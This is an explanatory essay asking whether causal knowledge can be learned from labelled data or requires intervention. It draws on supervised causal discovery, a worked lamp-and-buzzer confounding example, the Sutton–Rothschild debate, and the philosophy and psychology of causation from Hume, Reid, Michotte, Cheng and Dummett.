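# Can causal understanding be learned from labelled examples, or does it take interaction with the world?

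## What is the difference between learning causes from labels and learning them by acting?

Causal learning is learning what causes what, such as that a switch turns on a light or that smoking causes lung cancer. People do it from infancy. Philosophers have long argued over how it is possible, and in the eighteenth century David Hume asked where the idea of a cause comes from. Psychologists study causal learning in children and animals, and computer scientists try to build machines that do it.

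People can learn causes by acting or by being told. A child who flips a switch and sees the light come on learns by acting. The same child will probably learn that smoking causes cancer from an adult, without ever running the experiment. Training a machine on labelled examples is a much purer form of being told. Engineers give the machine thousands of examples with the right answers and adjust it until its own answers match. If the right answers are causal, the machine ends up producing causal answers. Whether it has learned what the child learned from the switch is a harder question, and the answer depends on exactly what each of them received.

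### Examples with the answer attached

Training on inputs paired with the correct output is labelled supervision; textbooks call it supervised learning. The standard illustration, which the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, uses too, is a heap of pictures, each marked "cat" or "non-cat". The learner is typically a neural network, which is a very long formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it. One round of training goes like this:

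1. A picture goes in.
2. The network computes a guess, say 0.3, on a scale where 1 means "cat".
3. The training program looks up the label. The picture shows a cat, so the label is 1.
4. A loss function turns the miss into a score. With squared error the score is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49.
5. The program works out which way to nudge each adjustable number so that the score falls, nudges them all slightly, and moves on to the next picture.

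After enough rounds of training, the network's guesses are good, and they may also be good on new pictures. That depends on the new inputs coming from the same probability distribution as the old ones, a condition Barto and Dietterich include in their definition of supervised learning in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*. If a network is trained on holiday photos and then used on pencil drawings, there is no guarantee that its answers will be right. This kind of change between training and use is called a distribution shift.

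A label can also be a causal claim instead of a word like "cat". *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) opens with a table of measurements from weather stations, where X is each station's altitude and Y is its mean temperature. The correct answer is "X causes Y", because moving a station up a mountain would lower its temperature reading, while warming the air around it would not change its altitude.

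A machine can be trained on this table in two ways that are easy to confuse. An engineer could treat each row as an example, with altitude as the input and temperature as the label. The machine would learn to predict temperature from altitude, or altitude from temperature if the columns were swapped, but neither task includes a causal claim. The engineer could instead treat the whole table as a single input and give it the causal label "X causes Y". This kind of training needs many tables, because each one is only a single example. Mooij and colleagues gathered 100 cause-effect pairs from 37 data sets, in fields from meteorology to economics, and gave their reasons for the direction they assigned to each.

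*The Randomized Causation Coefficient* (2014) describes the training procedure. Each table gets the label +1 if X causes Y and −1 if Y causes X. A program summarizes each table's statistical shape as a fixed-length list of numbers, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the list. The trained classifier then predicts the label of a new table. Other researchers have extended the idea from a single cause-and-effect arrow to whole diagrams of arrows, and *ML4C* (2021) calls this approach "supervised causal learning".

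The hard part is getting the labels, as *A Survey of Learning Causality with Data* (2018) notes, and a hundred labelled pairs is not many. Researchers usually get around the shortage by making up the data, as *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (2026) describes. They pick a causal diagram, have a computer generate a table from it, and use the diagram as the label. The label is correct because the table was generated from the diagram, but the table may not closely resemble real data.

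### One log, three causal stories

A small example shows why anybody would need a label when the table is available, and introduces most of the field's vocabulary.

A panel has a lamp and a buzzer, with X = 1 when the lamp is on and Y = 1 when the buzzer sounds. Somebody logs the panel thousands of times without touching it. Both devices are on in 40% of entries, both are off in 40%, only the lamp is on in 10%, and only the buzzer is on in 10%. Each device is therefore on in half the entries, and the buzzer sounds in 0.4/0.5 = 80% of the entries with the lamp on. This is written P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8, where the bar means "given that somebody observes".

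The wiring behind the panel can be described with a causal graph, a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. A structural causal model is a fuller description, which adds an equation for each variable that gives its value from its direct causes and chance. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) writes these equations with the sign ":=" because they are assignments that run one way only, like a line in a computer program. Here are three models of the panel.

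In the first, the lamp causes the buzzer. A fair coin toss sets the lamp's state, X. The buzzer's state, Y, matches X with probability 0.8 and is otherwise the opposite of X.

In the second, the buzzer causes the lamp. Now Y is the coin toss, and X copies Y with probability 0.8.

In the third, neither device affects the other. A hidden variable Z, perhaps a fluctuation in the power supply, is the coin toss. The lamp and the buzzer each copy Z independently with probability 0.887. They agree when both copy Z or both fail to, which has probability 0.887² + 0.113², or about 0.80. Z is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together though neither causes the other. In a stock example that Mooij and colleagues retell, countries with more breeding storks have more human births because big countries have more of both.

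All three models generate the same log, in which each device is on half the time and the two agree 80% of the time. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the general result that, without background knowledge or extra assumptions, nobody can tell these three structures apart by passively observing X and Y. (The two graphs without Z are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences among the variables.) A longer log would only measure the 80% more precisely, and all three models predict the same value. Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that more data alone won't resolve confounding, which calls for expert knowledge or a different kind of data. Some tables do contain subtler hints about causes than this log does, which is why researchers analyse the weather-station data without looking at the column names, but using those hints requires assumptions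 about how causes usually work.

The different kind of data comes from intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer decide its value. For example, somebody could disconnect the lamp from the panel and run it off a battery. To find out what a model predicts, we replace its equation for X with X := 1 and leave every other equation alone. On the graph, this erases the arrows that point into X. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X=1) for this, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is the probability that the buzzer sounds when somebody forces the lamp on.

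In the first model, the buzzer still copies the lamp with probability 0.8, so the answer is 0.8. In the second, the buzzer is a coin toss that never depended on the lamp, so the answer is 0.5. In the third, the buzzer follows Z, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the answer is again 0.5.

| Model | Buzzer on, when the lamp happens to be on | Buzzer on, when somebody forces the lamp on | Lamp on, when somebody forces the buzzer on |
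|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp causes buzzer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Buzzer causes lamp | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hidden Z causes both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Forcing the lamp cannot distinguish the second row from the third, so the experimenter has to force the buzzer as well. An experiment can also fail to distinguish between possible causes, so someone has to choose the right one to run.

Mooij and colleagues count X as a cause of Y if forcing X to one value gives Y a different distribution from forcing X to some other value. In the table's first model, the buzzer sounds 80% of the time when the lamp is forced on and 20% when it is forced off. In the other two models, it sounds 50% of the time either way. Someone who only wants to guess from the lamp whether the buzzer is sounding can rely on the log and be right 80% of the time, whatever the wiring. The wiring matters when someone wants to change something.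 For example, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe two genes whose activity correlates equally well with a trait, but knocking out one reduces the trait while knocking out the other leaves it unaffected.

### What the learner gets, and what it might learn

A learner that wants to know how the panel works could have any of five things to go on.

1. Unlabelled observation: the bare log. By itself this leaves all three models standing.
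2. Causal labels: the log, plus the statement "X causes Y" as a target for training, and many other logs with statements of their own.
3. Testimony: an engineer says that the lamp drives the buzzer. There may be no log at all.
4. Records of other people's interventions: the engineer's notebook, with entries for each time the engineer forced the lamp on or off and what the buzzer did.
5. Its own interventions: the learner gets the battery and the wires. Learning in which the learner chooses its own interventions and sees the results is interaction.

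Everything on this list except interaction can be passive learning, that is, learning from data whose collection the learner did not influence. Reading a notebook of someone else's experiments is passive in this sense, but much of the benefit of experiments does not depend on who performs them. If the engineer forced the lamp on a thousand times and the buzzer sounded in about 800 of those trials, the engineer and anyone who reads the notebook can both estimate P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) at about 0.8.

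The reader does need to know which entries the engineer forced. Suppose the buzzer causes the lamp, and the engineer sets the lamp by coin toss for half the session. Lamp and buzzer agree in 80% of the untouched entries and 50% of the forced ones. Without a column marking which entries were forced, the reader sees 65% agreement across the whole log, which looks like nothing more than a weaker correlation.

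Interaction lets a learner choose what to try next, but an action is an intervention only if it makes the variable it sets independent of that variable's usual causes. Suppose the casing of the earlier panel with the hidden Z hums whenever Z is 1, and a learner has got into the habit of switching the lamp on when it hears the hum and off when the hum stops. Lamp and buzzer now agree in 88.7% of cases, *more* than before anyone touched the panel, and Z still determines whether the lamp is on, through the learner. The simplest way to ensure independence is to toss a coin to decide when to act.

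A learner can acquire several different things, and many arguments about machines and causation confuse them. It may learn particular causal facts, such as that this lamp drives this buzzer. It may learn the skill of discovering new causal facts, so that, given a fan and a heater, it knows to force first one and then the other. Or it may acquire the concept of cause, the idea that one thing can *make* another happen rather than just occur alongside it.

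Someone can easily know a causal fact without knowing how to find causes. A person who has heard the engineer's remark knows the fact about the lamp but may have no idea how to investigate a fan. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that purely passive training can teach the skill of finding causes in some settings, especially when the training includes explanations. The paper also predicts that training that includes action will give more robust results.

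The classifier that outputs +1 or −1 can guess at new causal facts from new tables without doing experiments, which is a skill of sorts. Whether it has the concept of causation is less clear. The program would run the same way if +1 stood for something unrelated to causation, such as the day the table was recorded. Nothing in its training connects the number to what would happen if somebody forced X, so the researcher has to supply that interpretation. Lange and Kording set a fairly low bar, counting as causal any model that distinguishes an agent's actions and interventions from observations. A learner meets this standard if it answers 0.8 when asked about a lamp that happens to be on and 0.5 when asked about a lamp that somebody forces on. Many philosophers would require more before saying that a learner has the concept.

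### Do squirrels need labels?

One objection to learning from labels is that animals never receive them. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that Richard Sutton helped found, the learner tries actions and receives a numerical reward. The reward measures how good the chosen action was, but doesn't show which action would have been best. Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal, when each reading gives the strength at the current spot but not the direction of a better one.

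In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." Animals see one event follow another, he said, and they act and experience the consequences, but nobody gives them examples of correct behaviour. When Patel brought up school, Sutton called formal schooling an exception on which nobody should base a theory, adding that "squirrels don't go to school." Patel then raised Arctic seal hunting, which, according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, involves a long chain of steps that no hunter could reason out alone and everyone has to copy from their elders. Sutton accepted this account but still considered the copying "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction. He has since co-founded Oak Lab, which, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, aims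 to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people.

Prediction, as it appears in Sutton's account, follows the same steps as training the cat classifier: input, guess, right answer, correction. An animal expects one thing, encounters another and adjusts. It doesn't need an annotator because what happens next shows it the right answer.

In reply to Sutton, Rothschild argues that learning is supervised when something provides a target against which to score the current guess, and that the target need not come from a person. To train a language model, a program hides a word in a text and has the model guess it. The hidden word is the label, so nobody has to write one. Game-playing systems can also learn from targets, even though the only feedback in chess is the result at the end. A standard method called temporal-difference learning creates targets during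 the game. If the system rates its current position as a 60% chance of winning, and a move later rates the new position at 40%, the training program treats the later estimate as the label for the earlier one and moves the 60% slightly towards 40%. The last estimate is adjusted towards the actual result of the game, which therefore influences the earlier estimates too.

Rothschild takes this as support for a modest version of associationism, the old view that minds learn by gradually forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. The version is modest because Rothschild thinks the correction works only inside computational structures that no associationist imagined. Rothschild also grants that Sutton is probably right about labels in the literal sense, and that it would be trivial to say that any learning *could* count as supervised. The substantive claim is that so many problems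 turned out to be solvable as supervised learning.

Much of Sutton's objection seems to survive, judging by the account of Dietterich and Barto, who worked with Sutton for decades. They agree that temporal-difference learning can look like supervised learning from labels, but give two reasons why it differs. The targets come from the learner's own estimates, which may be badly wrong, rather than from a teacher. The distribution of examples also isn't fixed, because the learner's choices determine which situations it meets.

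In their example, an expert drives down a highway while a machine records each position on the road and how the expert steered there, then learns to steer from these labelled examples. Even if it gets 99.99% of those positions right, it eventually makes a mistake and the right wheels leave the road. The expert never put the car there, so no label covers the situation, and the machine could steer in any direction next. A learner that had driven for itself would have gone off the road, received a large penalty, and learned to stay away from the edge. This seems the stronger half of Sutton's case. The labels were all correct, but they described only the consequences of the expert's driving.

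Sutton makes a similar complaint about language models. He thinks they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel asked whether a model already does the latter when it predicts the next word and updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next word is what the model ought to say, whereas a prediction about the world concerns what comes back after one has acted. Both accept that the model guesses and is then corrected, but they disagree about where the correction comes from. If a text contains the sentence "the lamp makes the buzzer sound", training pushes the model towards the writer's words, even if the writer had the wiring backwards.

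A learner can use both labels and action. Barto and Dietterich describe a family of methods in which every time the learner acts and sees what follows, it gains a training example, with the situation and the action as input and the outcome as label. An ordinary supervised algorithm can then learn from these examples. On the panel, a learner could set the lamp by coin toss, guess whether the buzzer will sound, and correct its guess after observing the result. This is both interaction and labelled supervision. If the buzzer in fact drives the lamp, the learner's estimated probability that the buzzer will sound when the lamp is on will settle at 0.5. The same network, trained with the same loss function on a log kept by someone who touched nothing, will settle at 0.8. The correction is calculated the same way in both cases, but the cases differ in where the correcting signal came from and in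 who or what had set the lamp.

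## Where did Hume say the idea of cause comes from?

Nobody can learn that a lamp drives a buzzer without some idea of one thing driving another. The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked where people get that idea, and philosophers and psychologists still dispute his answer. He first gave it in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, whose first two books came out in January 1739. An anonymous pamphlet promoting the *Treatise* followed in March 1740, and scholars now generally agree that Hume wrote that too, according to Millican's *Abstract of the Treatise*. Hume rewrote his answer in 1748 for *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. All three works use the example of one billiard ball hitting another.

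### What a single collision leaves out

Hume's argument rests on the claim that every idea copies an earlier impression or combines several such copies, which commentators call the copy principle. In *An Abstract of a Book lately Published* (the pamphlet), he divides the contents of the mind into impressions, which are vivid, and ideas, which are faint. Seeing scarlet is an impression, and thinking about scarlet afterwards is an idea. Hume uses the principle to test grand words such as "substance" and "power". He asks which impression the idea came from, and if nobody can find one, he concludes that the word means nothing.

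Hume looked for the impression that gives us the idea of a cause. When one ball strikes another, the first touches the second and moves before it does. The same thing happens every time with similar balls, which Hume calls constant conjunction. He reports finding nothing else there, however closely one looks.

Hume points out in *Of knowledge and probability* that one thing can be next to another and come before it without causing it. When we call something a cause, we also suppose a necessary connexion, meaning that the second ball *had* to move. By the copy principle, there must be an impression of that necessity, but a single collision doesn't supply one.

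Hume argues that if we could see the power in the first ball, we could predict what it would do before we had ever watched a collision. He tests whether we could by imagining Adam, newly created with perfect reasoning and no experience. Adam could not tell from the look of water that it would drown him, or from the warmth of fire that it would burn him. Shown a ball rolling towards another, he could imagine both balls stopping dead, or the first one bouncing back, and nothing he saw would give him a reason to expect one outcome over the others.

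### What repetition changes

Most people who have watched a hundred collisions between billiard balls are sure what will happen in the next one, even though the hundredth looked just like the first. Hume argues in *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, a chapter of the *Treatise*, that the repetition cannot have added anything to the balls, because a collision today and one a year ago have no influence on each other, and either could have happened without the other.

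Repetition does change the observer, however. After enough collisions, an observer who sees the first ball approaching immediately thinks of the second ball moving, and feels the mind make this transition. The feeling appears only after repetition, and Hume can find no other candidate for the impression that the idea of necessity copies. He therefore concludes that "necessity is something, that exists in the mind, not in objects."

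Hume calls this habit rather than reasoning because reasoning would not need the repetition. Someone who works out a property of one circle learns as much about that property as they would from examining every circle. If we inferred the second ball's motion from the first's in the same way, one collision would teach us as much as a thousand. A child who has touched a candle flame avoids candles, and it's hard to believe that the child relies on an argument that philosophers have never managed to write down.

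People still talk as if the necessity were in the billiard balls. Hume attributes this to the mind's tendency "to spread itself on external objects", much as we place a smell in the fruit that gives it off.

On the traditional reading, Hume held that causation in the world is nothing more than regular succession. Others, including Galen Strawson, think that Hume believed in real powers and denied only that we can form an idea of them. The *Treatise* locates the power of causes in the mind that considers them, which seems to support the traditional reading. Yet in the same chapter Hume allows that objects may have qualities "with which we are utterly unacquainted", and that nature operates independently of our thoughts. On either reading, the idea of cause comes from a habit in the observer, so the dispute matters less for the question of where the idea originates.

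### Two definitions and eight rules

Hume ends up with two definitions of a cause, and they are not equivalent. Hume, in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, the section of the *Enquiry* that reworks the *Treatise* chapter, gives them roughly as follows:

1. A cause is an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second.
2. A cause is an object followed by another, where the appearance of the first always carries the thought to the second.

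Hume's first definition of cause is about events, and his second is about somebody's mind. A regularity that nobody has noticed would satisfy only the first. If a superstitious gambler always thinks of winning when he thinks of his lucky hat, the hat and the win would come close to satisfying the second, regardless of how the dice fall. In the *Treatise*, both definitions also required cause and effect to be next to each other. Hume Texts Online's *Overview of Treatise 1 3 1 10* calls this a loose end, because Hume also held that smells and feelings have no location but can still be causes. He dropped the requirement in the *Enquiry*.

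Both definitions can give the wrong answer when there is a confounder. Suppose a hidden power fluctuation drives both the lamp and the buzzer, and the lamp always lights a moment before the buzzer sounds. Anyone who has watched the panel for an hour will expect the buzzer when the lamp lights. The lamp is therefore the cause by both definitions, but lighting it from a battery would not make the buzzer sound.

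Hume immediately follows his first definition with a gloss that could serve as a better one: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He presents this as a restatement, but it means something different. If somebody had removed the lamp's bulb, the buzzer would still have sounded, so the lamp is not a cause under the gloss.

Hume recognized that regularities can mislead. In the section of the *Treatise* called *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, he lists eight rules for telling when one thing really is the cause of another. The first three restate his definition: the cause touches the effect, comes before it, and always goes with it. The fourth is that the same cause always has the same effect, and the same effect always has the same cause. The rest follow from the fourth and resemble advice for running experiments. Hume says to look for a shared quality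 when different objects have the same effect, and for a difference when similar objects have different effects. If the effect grows and shrinks with the cause, each part of the cause is probably responsible for part of the effect, though he warns against extending this too far, since more warmth is pleasant only up to a point. An object that exists for a while before its effect appears needed help from something else. A century later, John Stuart Mill's methods of agreement, difference and concomitant variation included many of the same ideas.

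Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* connects these rules with Hume's earlier contrast between the reflective general rules of the wise and the hasty ones of the vulgar. So habit is only the first part of Hume's account of causal *judgment*. Because nature mixes many circumstances together, Hume tells the investigator to remove whatever is superfluous and "enquire by new experiments" whether each remaining circumstance was essential. He also allows that a single careful experiment can establish a cause. One experiment can't form a habit about that particular pair of events, but the experimenter already has a habit, built on millions of cases, of expecting like causes to have like effects.

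So Hume thinks that people get the concept of cause by watching, but that the skill of finding causes, at its best, involves experiments.

### Willing an arm to move

One objection to Hume is that the idea of cause comes from acting. We may see no power when one billiard ball strikes another, but we seem to feel power when we raise an arm. If that feeling is the source of the idea, a learner that only watches will never have the idea. Hume answered this objection in all three works, at greatest length in the *Enquiry*.

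According to Hume, people learn from experience that their arms move when they will them to, just as they learn that flame is hot. But he argues that they never perceive *how* the willing moves the arm, and he gives three reasons.

Nobody understands how a mind acts on a body. Hume says that moving mountains by a secret wish would be no more mysterious than moving a finger. If we perceived the power of the will, we would know what connects the will to the movement, and we don't.

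Hume also points out that people can move their tongue and fingers at will, but not their heart or liver. If they felt a power in the first case and its absence in the second, they would know why the will controls only some parts of the body, without having to try. But they only find out by trying. Hume adds the case of a man suddenly paralysed in one leg, who at first keeps trying to use it. He is as conscious of commanding the leg as a healthy person is, yet he has no power to move it. Since Hume takes consciousness never to deceive, he concludes that the healthy person isn't conscious of a power either.

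The third reason comes from anatomy. The will moves the arm only indirectly, through a chain of events in nerves, muscles and what Hume's contemporaries called "animal spirits". Most people have never heard of the early links in this chain. Hume argues that someone can't be directly aware of a power to move their arm if the only power they have is to move something else that they know nothing about.

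Hume argues that the idea of cause doesn't come from controlling our own thoughts either. People can call up an idea at will, but they have much less control over their feelings. Hume observes that they also control their thoughts better in the morning than in the evening, and better when fasting than after a full meal. People again learn these differences only from experience.

That leaves the feeling of effort, the strain of pushing against something heavy, which Hume discusses in a footnote under the Latin name *nisus*. He argues that we ascribe power to many things that never strain, including stones and our own minds when a thought comes easily. Nor can we tell from the strain alone what will follow; a person who had never pushed anything could not work out from the feeling that a cart would roll. But Hume admits that the feeling of effort "enters very much into" the ordinary, inaccurate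 idea of power. In another note, he adds that animals always feel some effort when they move things, and that people tend to imagine similar feelings in lifeless objects.

Some modern evidence supports Hume, at least about how little people perceive of what moves them. Ichien and Cheng's *Revisiting Hume in the 21st century* describes a 1992 experiment in which Brasil-Neto and colleagues asked people to choose which index finger to extend when they heard a signal. Meanwhile, the experimenters magnetically stimulated the motor area on one side of the brain. Participants more often moved the hand on the opposite side from the stimulation, but none noticed any influence, and they felt they were choosing freely. This shows that people can miss a cause of *which* finger they move, but it leaves open whether they feel some power in moving it.

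If Hume is right about the will, action plays no special part in acquiring the idea of cause. The *Enquiry* describes a person of excellent reasoning who arrives suddenly in the world and watches one event follow another. At first the person has no idea of cause and effect, but after living long enough to see similar events constantly conjoined, starts to infer one from the other. Hume never mentions the person doing anything. The child with the candle does reach out, but Hume's explanation uses only the fact that pain followed the touch.

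Hume's newcomer has no teacher either. Hume treats testimony as one more case of inference from effect to cause. We infer facts from people's words because we have found that the two usually go together, and we do this far too readily. Testimony can therefore pass on a causal fact, but it could hardly be the original source of the concept of cause. By the copy principle, the words "X causes Y" would mean nothing to a listener who had never felt the mind's habitual transition from one event to the one that usually follows. Hume's learner needs only a sequence of events and a mind that forms habits, and can do without labels or action.

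### Reid and Maine de Biran answer for effort

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that the idea of cause very probably does come from our voluntary exertions. In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he argued that a being that was not conscious of exerting itself would have no conception of a cause or of active power. He also objected to defining cause as constant conjunction, because day and night have always followed each other and nobody thinks that either causes the other.

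Reid agreed with Hume that people learn from experience which movements follow their willing, and that they don't know how the will acts on the nerves, or even whether it acts on them directly. But he thought a person can know that a movement depends on their will, and so have a notion of active power, without knowing anything about the mechanism. Reid also rejected the copy principle, so he didn't need to find a separate sensation of power for the idea to copy.

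The French philosopher Maine de Biran, writing in the early nineteenth century, went further and made willed effort the basic fact of all self-knowledge. He thought that when we push against the resistance of our own muscles, we are aware of both a force that is ourselves and something that resists it. For him, this is already an experience of a cause acting, and our ideas of other causes derive from it. He accused Hume of confusing the experience of effort with an anatomist's view of the body from outside. Requiring that experience to reveal nerves and muscles before it counts as awareness of power, he argued, is like requiring people to see their own optic nerve before they can claim to see colours.

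This reply seems to damage two of Hume's three arguments, the ones from mind and body and from anatomy. Both assume that to feel a power one must know how it works. Hume says explicitly that to know a power is to know the very circumstance in the cause that enables it to produce the effect. Few people would accept that standard for pain, for example, which anyone can feel without knowing what the nerves are doing.

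The example of the paralysed man is harder to dismiss. He tries to move his leg, and the effort feels as it always did, but the leg doesn't move. A defender of effort can say that he really is exerting a force, one that no longer reaches the leg. But then someone can feel the effort without its succeeding, so people still have to learn from experience what effort brings about. If the idea of cause is an idea of effort, the defender must also explain how anyone applies it to a billiard ball, which doesn't try to do anything. Hume would say that this transfer is the muddle he described in his footnote. Modern agency theories of causation, which tie the concept to what an agent could bring about, face the same problem.

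### Seeing one shape launch another

The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte disagreed with Hume. In work published in 1946, he claimed that people see causation directly, even in a single event.

In Michotte's basic display, as Ichien and Cheng describe it, the viewer looks at an object, B, in the middle of a screen. A second object, A, comes in from the left at a constant speed and stops when it touches B, and B then moves off to the right. Viewers often say that A launched B or sent it off. They lose this impression if B doesn't start moving within a few tenths of a second of the contact, or if A stops short of B. Michotte concluded that people directly experience the production of movement, and that Hume was wrong to say we never observe any tie between cause and effect.

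Another of Michotte's own experiments counts against this conclusion. Everything from the moment of contact onwards is the same as before, but B moves to and fro by itself before A arrives. A touches B just as it comes to rest and is about to head right again. Viewers now see no launching, and B's movement seems unrelated to A. Ichien and Cheng argue that if causation were visible in the collision, it should be equally visible in both displays, just as an apple in a bowl stays visible when somebody adds a second apple. They think the visual system produces the impression of launching rather than receiving it.

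They have a second argument from physics. Suppose ball A rolls into a stationary ball B and stops, while B rolls away. A camera travelling alongside A at A's original speed films the collision, with no background in view. On the film, A sits still until B hits it. People who watch the film say that B caused A to move, while people who watch the collision directly say that A caused B to move, though both groups saw the same event.

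Michotte could fairly reply that B's earlier movement is also part of what the viewer sees, so the two displays give the eye different input. And even if Ichien and Cheng are right that launching is the visual system's own contribution, they have defended only half of Hume's account, because that contribution might be built in rather than a product of *habit*.

Infants seem like good subjects for testing this, because they have had less time to form habits. In *Do six-month-old infants perceive causality?* (1987), Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble relied on babies getting bored. They showed one group of six-month-olds a film of a red brick hitting a green brick, which moved off at once. A second group saw the same film with a delay of about half a second between contact and movement. In adults, that delay removes the impression that the first brick launched the second. Once the babies had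 lost interest, the experimenters played each group's film backwards.

Running the film backwards reverses the direction of movement for both groups. In the launching film, to a viewer who sees causation in it, the brick that pushed also becomes the one that is pushed. Infants who had been watching launching recovered more interest at the reversal than those who had been watching the delayed version. Bélanger and Desrochers (2001), in *Can 6-month-old infants process causality in different types of causal events?*, also found that six-month-olds recognise causality in direct launching. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022), in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, credit infants with a rich understanding of contact causality by that age.

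The infants' responses can also be explained without assuming that they perceived a cause. In an earlier series of experiments with infants of around 30 weeks, Leslie found signs that they might be ranking events by how continuous they are in space and time, which an infant could do without any notion of one brick *making* the other move. The reversal test was a good way to address this problem, because running a film backwards doesn't change its continuity. Still, an infant who sees the launching as one smooth movement and the delayed film as two separate movements might find the reversed launching more striking for that reason alone.

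A Humean could also reply that six months is plenty of time to watch things bump into each other, so these infants may already have the habit. Hume also expected people not to notice the habit in themselves. A traveller who stops at a river bank thinks of sinking before he has time to reflect, without recalling past drownings. Hume thought custom was hardest to notice where it was strongest, which is why people believe they could have predicted the result of a collision without any experience. On this view, adults who "just see" launching are, like the traveller, relying on past experience without noticing it.

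I think the strongest answer goes back to Adam, though.

Hume's test for perceiving a power was whether we could foresee the effect from the cause alone. Michotte's viewers see the launching only once B has moved. If B had stayed put or A had bounced back, they would have seen that instead. There may well be an early, perhaps unlearned, impression of launching. Such an impression would count against Hume's claim that a single case gives us no impression at all, but it would not be a perception that B *had* to move.

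### Estimating a power nobody can see

Patricia Cheng, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a theory of causal learning in 1997. Like Hume, she starts from the premise that the learner sees only events, such as who took a medicine and who had a headache. But in her theory the learner already assumes that causes have powers to produce effects, and uses the frequencies of events to estimate how strong a given power is. Hume would have asked which impression this idea of power copies. Cheng's theory doesn't need one, because the learner has the assumption before seeing the events.

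Ichien and Cheng use an example with two groups of 36 patients to ask how strongly a medicine causes headaches. In the group that doesn't take the medicine, 12 patients get a headache, compared with 30 in the group that does.

Subtraction gives 18/36, or 0.5. But 12 of the patients who took the medicine would presumably have had a headache anyway, so the medicine could make a visible difference only in the other 24. It gave 18 of them a headache. Its power is therefore 18/24, or 0.75.

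In general, write c for the candidate cause, e for the effect, and q for the power of c, meaning the probability that c produces e when c is present. Call everything else that might produce e the background. The effect occurs if the background produces it, or c does, or both do. If the two act independently, then

P(e | c) = P(e | not c) + q − q × P(e | not c)

where the last term avoids counting twice the cases in which both would have produced the effect. Solving for q gives Cheng's formula for generative power:

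q = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (1 − P(e | not c))

With the headache numbers, that is (30/36 − 12/36) / (1 − 12/36), which is 0.75 again. If every patient had a headache without the medicine, the denominator would be zero and the result would be undefined. That seems right, since we couldn't tell from these patients whether the medicine causes headaches.

Power and plain difference give different predictions when the background rate changes. The table uses Ichien and Cheng's three groups of patients. The 27 in the second row is what a power of 0.75 predicts for people who otherwise never get headaches.

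| Headaches without medicine | Headaches with medicine | Difference | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 36 | 30 of 36 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0 of 36 | 27 of 36 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 of 36 | 24 of 36 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Ichien and Cheng argue that only power gives knowledge that carries over from one setting to another. If a learner takes the difference of 0.5 from the first group as the medicine's strength, and later combines it with a background of 12/36 by the rule for independent causes, the prediction is 24 headaches, when there were 30. This comparison is a little unfair, because a learner who subtracted and then added would correctly predict 30. But with a background of 24 headaches in 36 patients, that learner would add 18 and predict 42 headaches, more than the number of patients.

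They also report that human judgments fit the power formula better than the simple difference, though Cheng is an author of every study they cite for this.

The formula works only if no causes are preventing the effect and the medicine acts independently of the background causes. Most importantly, the background causes must be equally common with and without the medicine, a condition Cheng calls "no confounding". The example assigns patients to the two groups at random to meet this condition.

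The lamp and buzzer example shows what happens without it. In the log recorded while nobody was setting the lamp, the buzzer sounds in 80% of the entries with the lamp on and 20% of those with it off, so the formula gives the lamp a power of (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.75, for all three wirings. If somebody sets the lamp by coin toss, the calculated power stays at 0.75 when the lamp drives the buzzer, but drops to zero when the buzzer drives the lamp or a hidden fluctuation drives both.

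## Could a being that never acts have the idea of cause?

Hume thought a newcomer to the world could get the idea of cause by watching it, while Reid thought only a being conscious of its own exertions could. The British philosopher Michael Dummett took a position between them in *Bringing About the Past* (1964). He imagined an intelligent tree that observes events and talks to other trees but cannot intervene in anything.

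Dummett believes that people could arrive at causal beliefs only by starting with cases in which the cause is their own voluntary action. He is also inclined to think, in apparent conflict with this, that the tree could have some concept of cause, though a different one from ours. Our concept is tied to acting for a purpose. If striking a match causes a flame, and we can strike the match, then it must make sense to strike it *in order to* get the flame. The tree never does anything in order to get something else, so it can use causes only to explain what it sees.

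To show what the tree could do with such a concept, Dummett imagines a world like ours running backwards. A sapling shrinks to a pip. An apple forms around the pip from ingredients in the soil, starts to roll, picks up speed, bounces a few times, then shoots upwards and attaches itself to a branch. Trees that tried to explain this by what came before would struggle, because nothing they could see beforehand would account for when the apple set off or in which direction. Even if they could follow every molecule in the soil, they would have to accept a huge coincidence, that random jostling always delivered apples to apple trees. They would do better to explain each event by what came after it.

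Dummett concludes that beings who only observe could discover which way causes run in their world. A regular sequence is just as regular when read backwards, but one direction leaves fewer coincidences, so their concept of cause goes beyond constant conjunction. They would see no absurdity in a cause that comes after its effect. An agent would, because using such a cause would mean doing something today so that something else should have happened yesterday.

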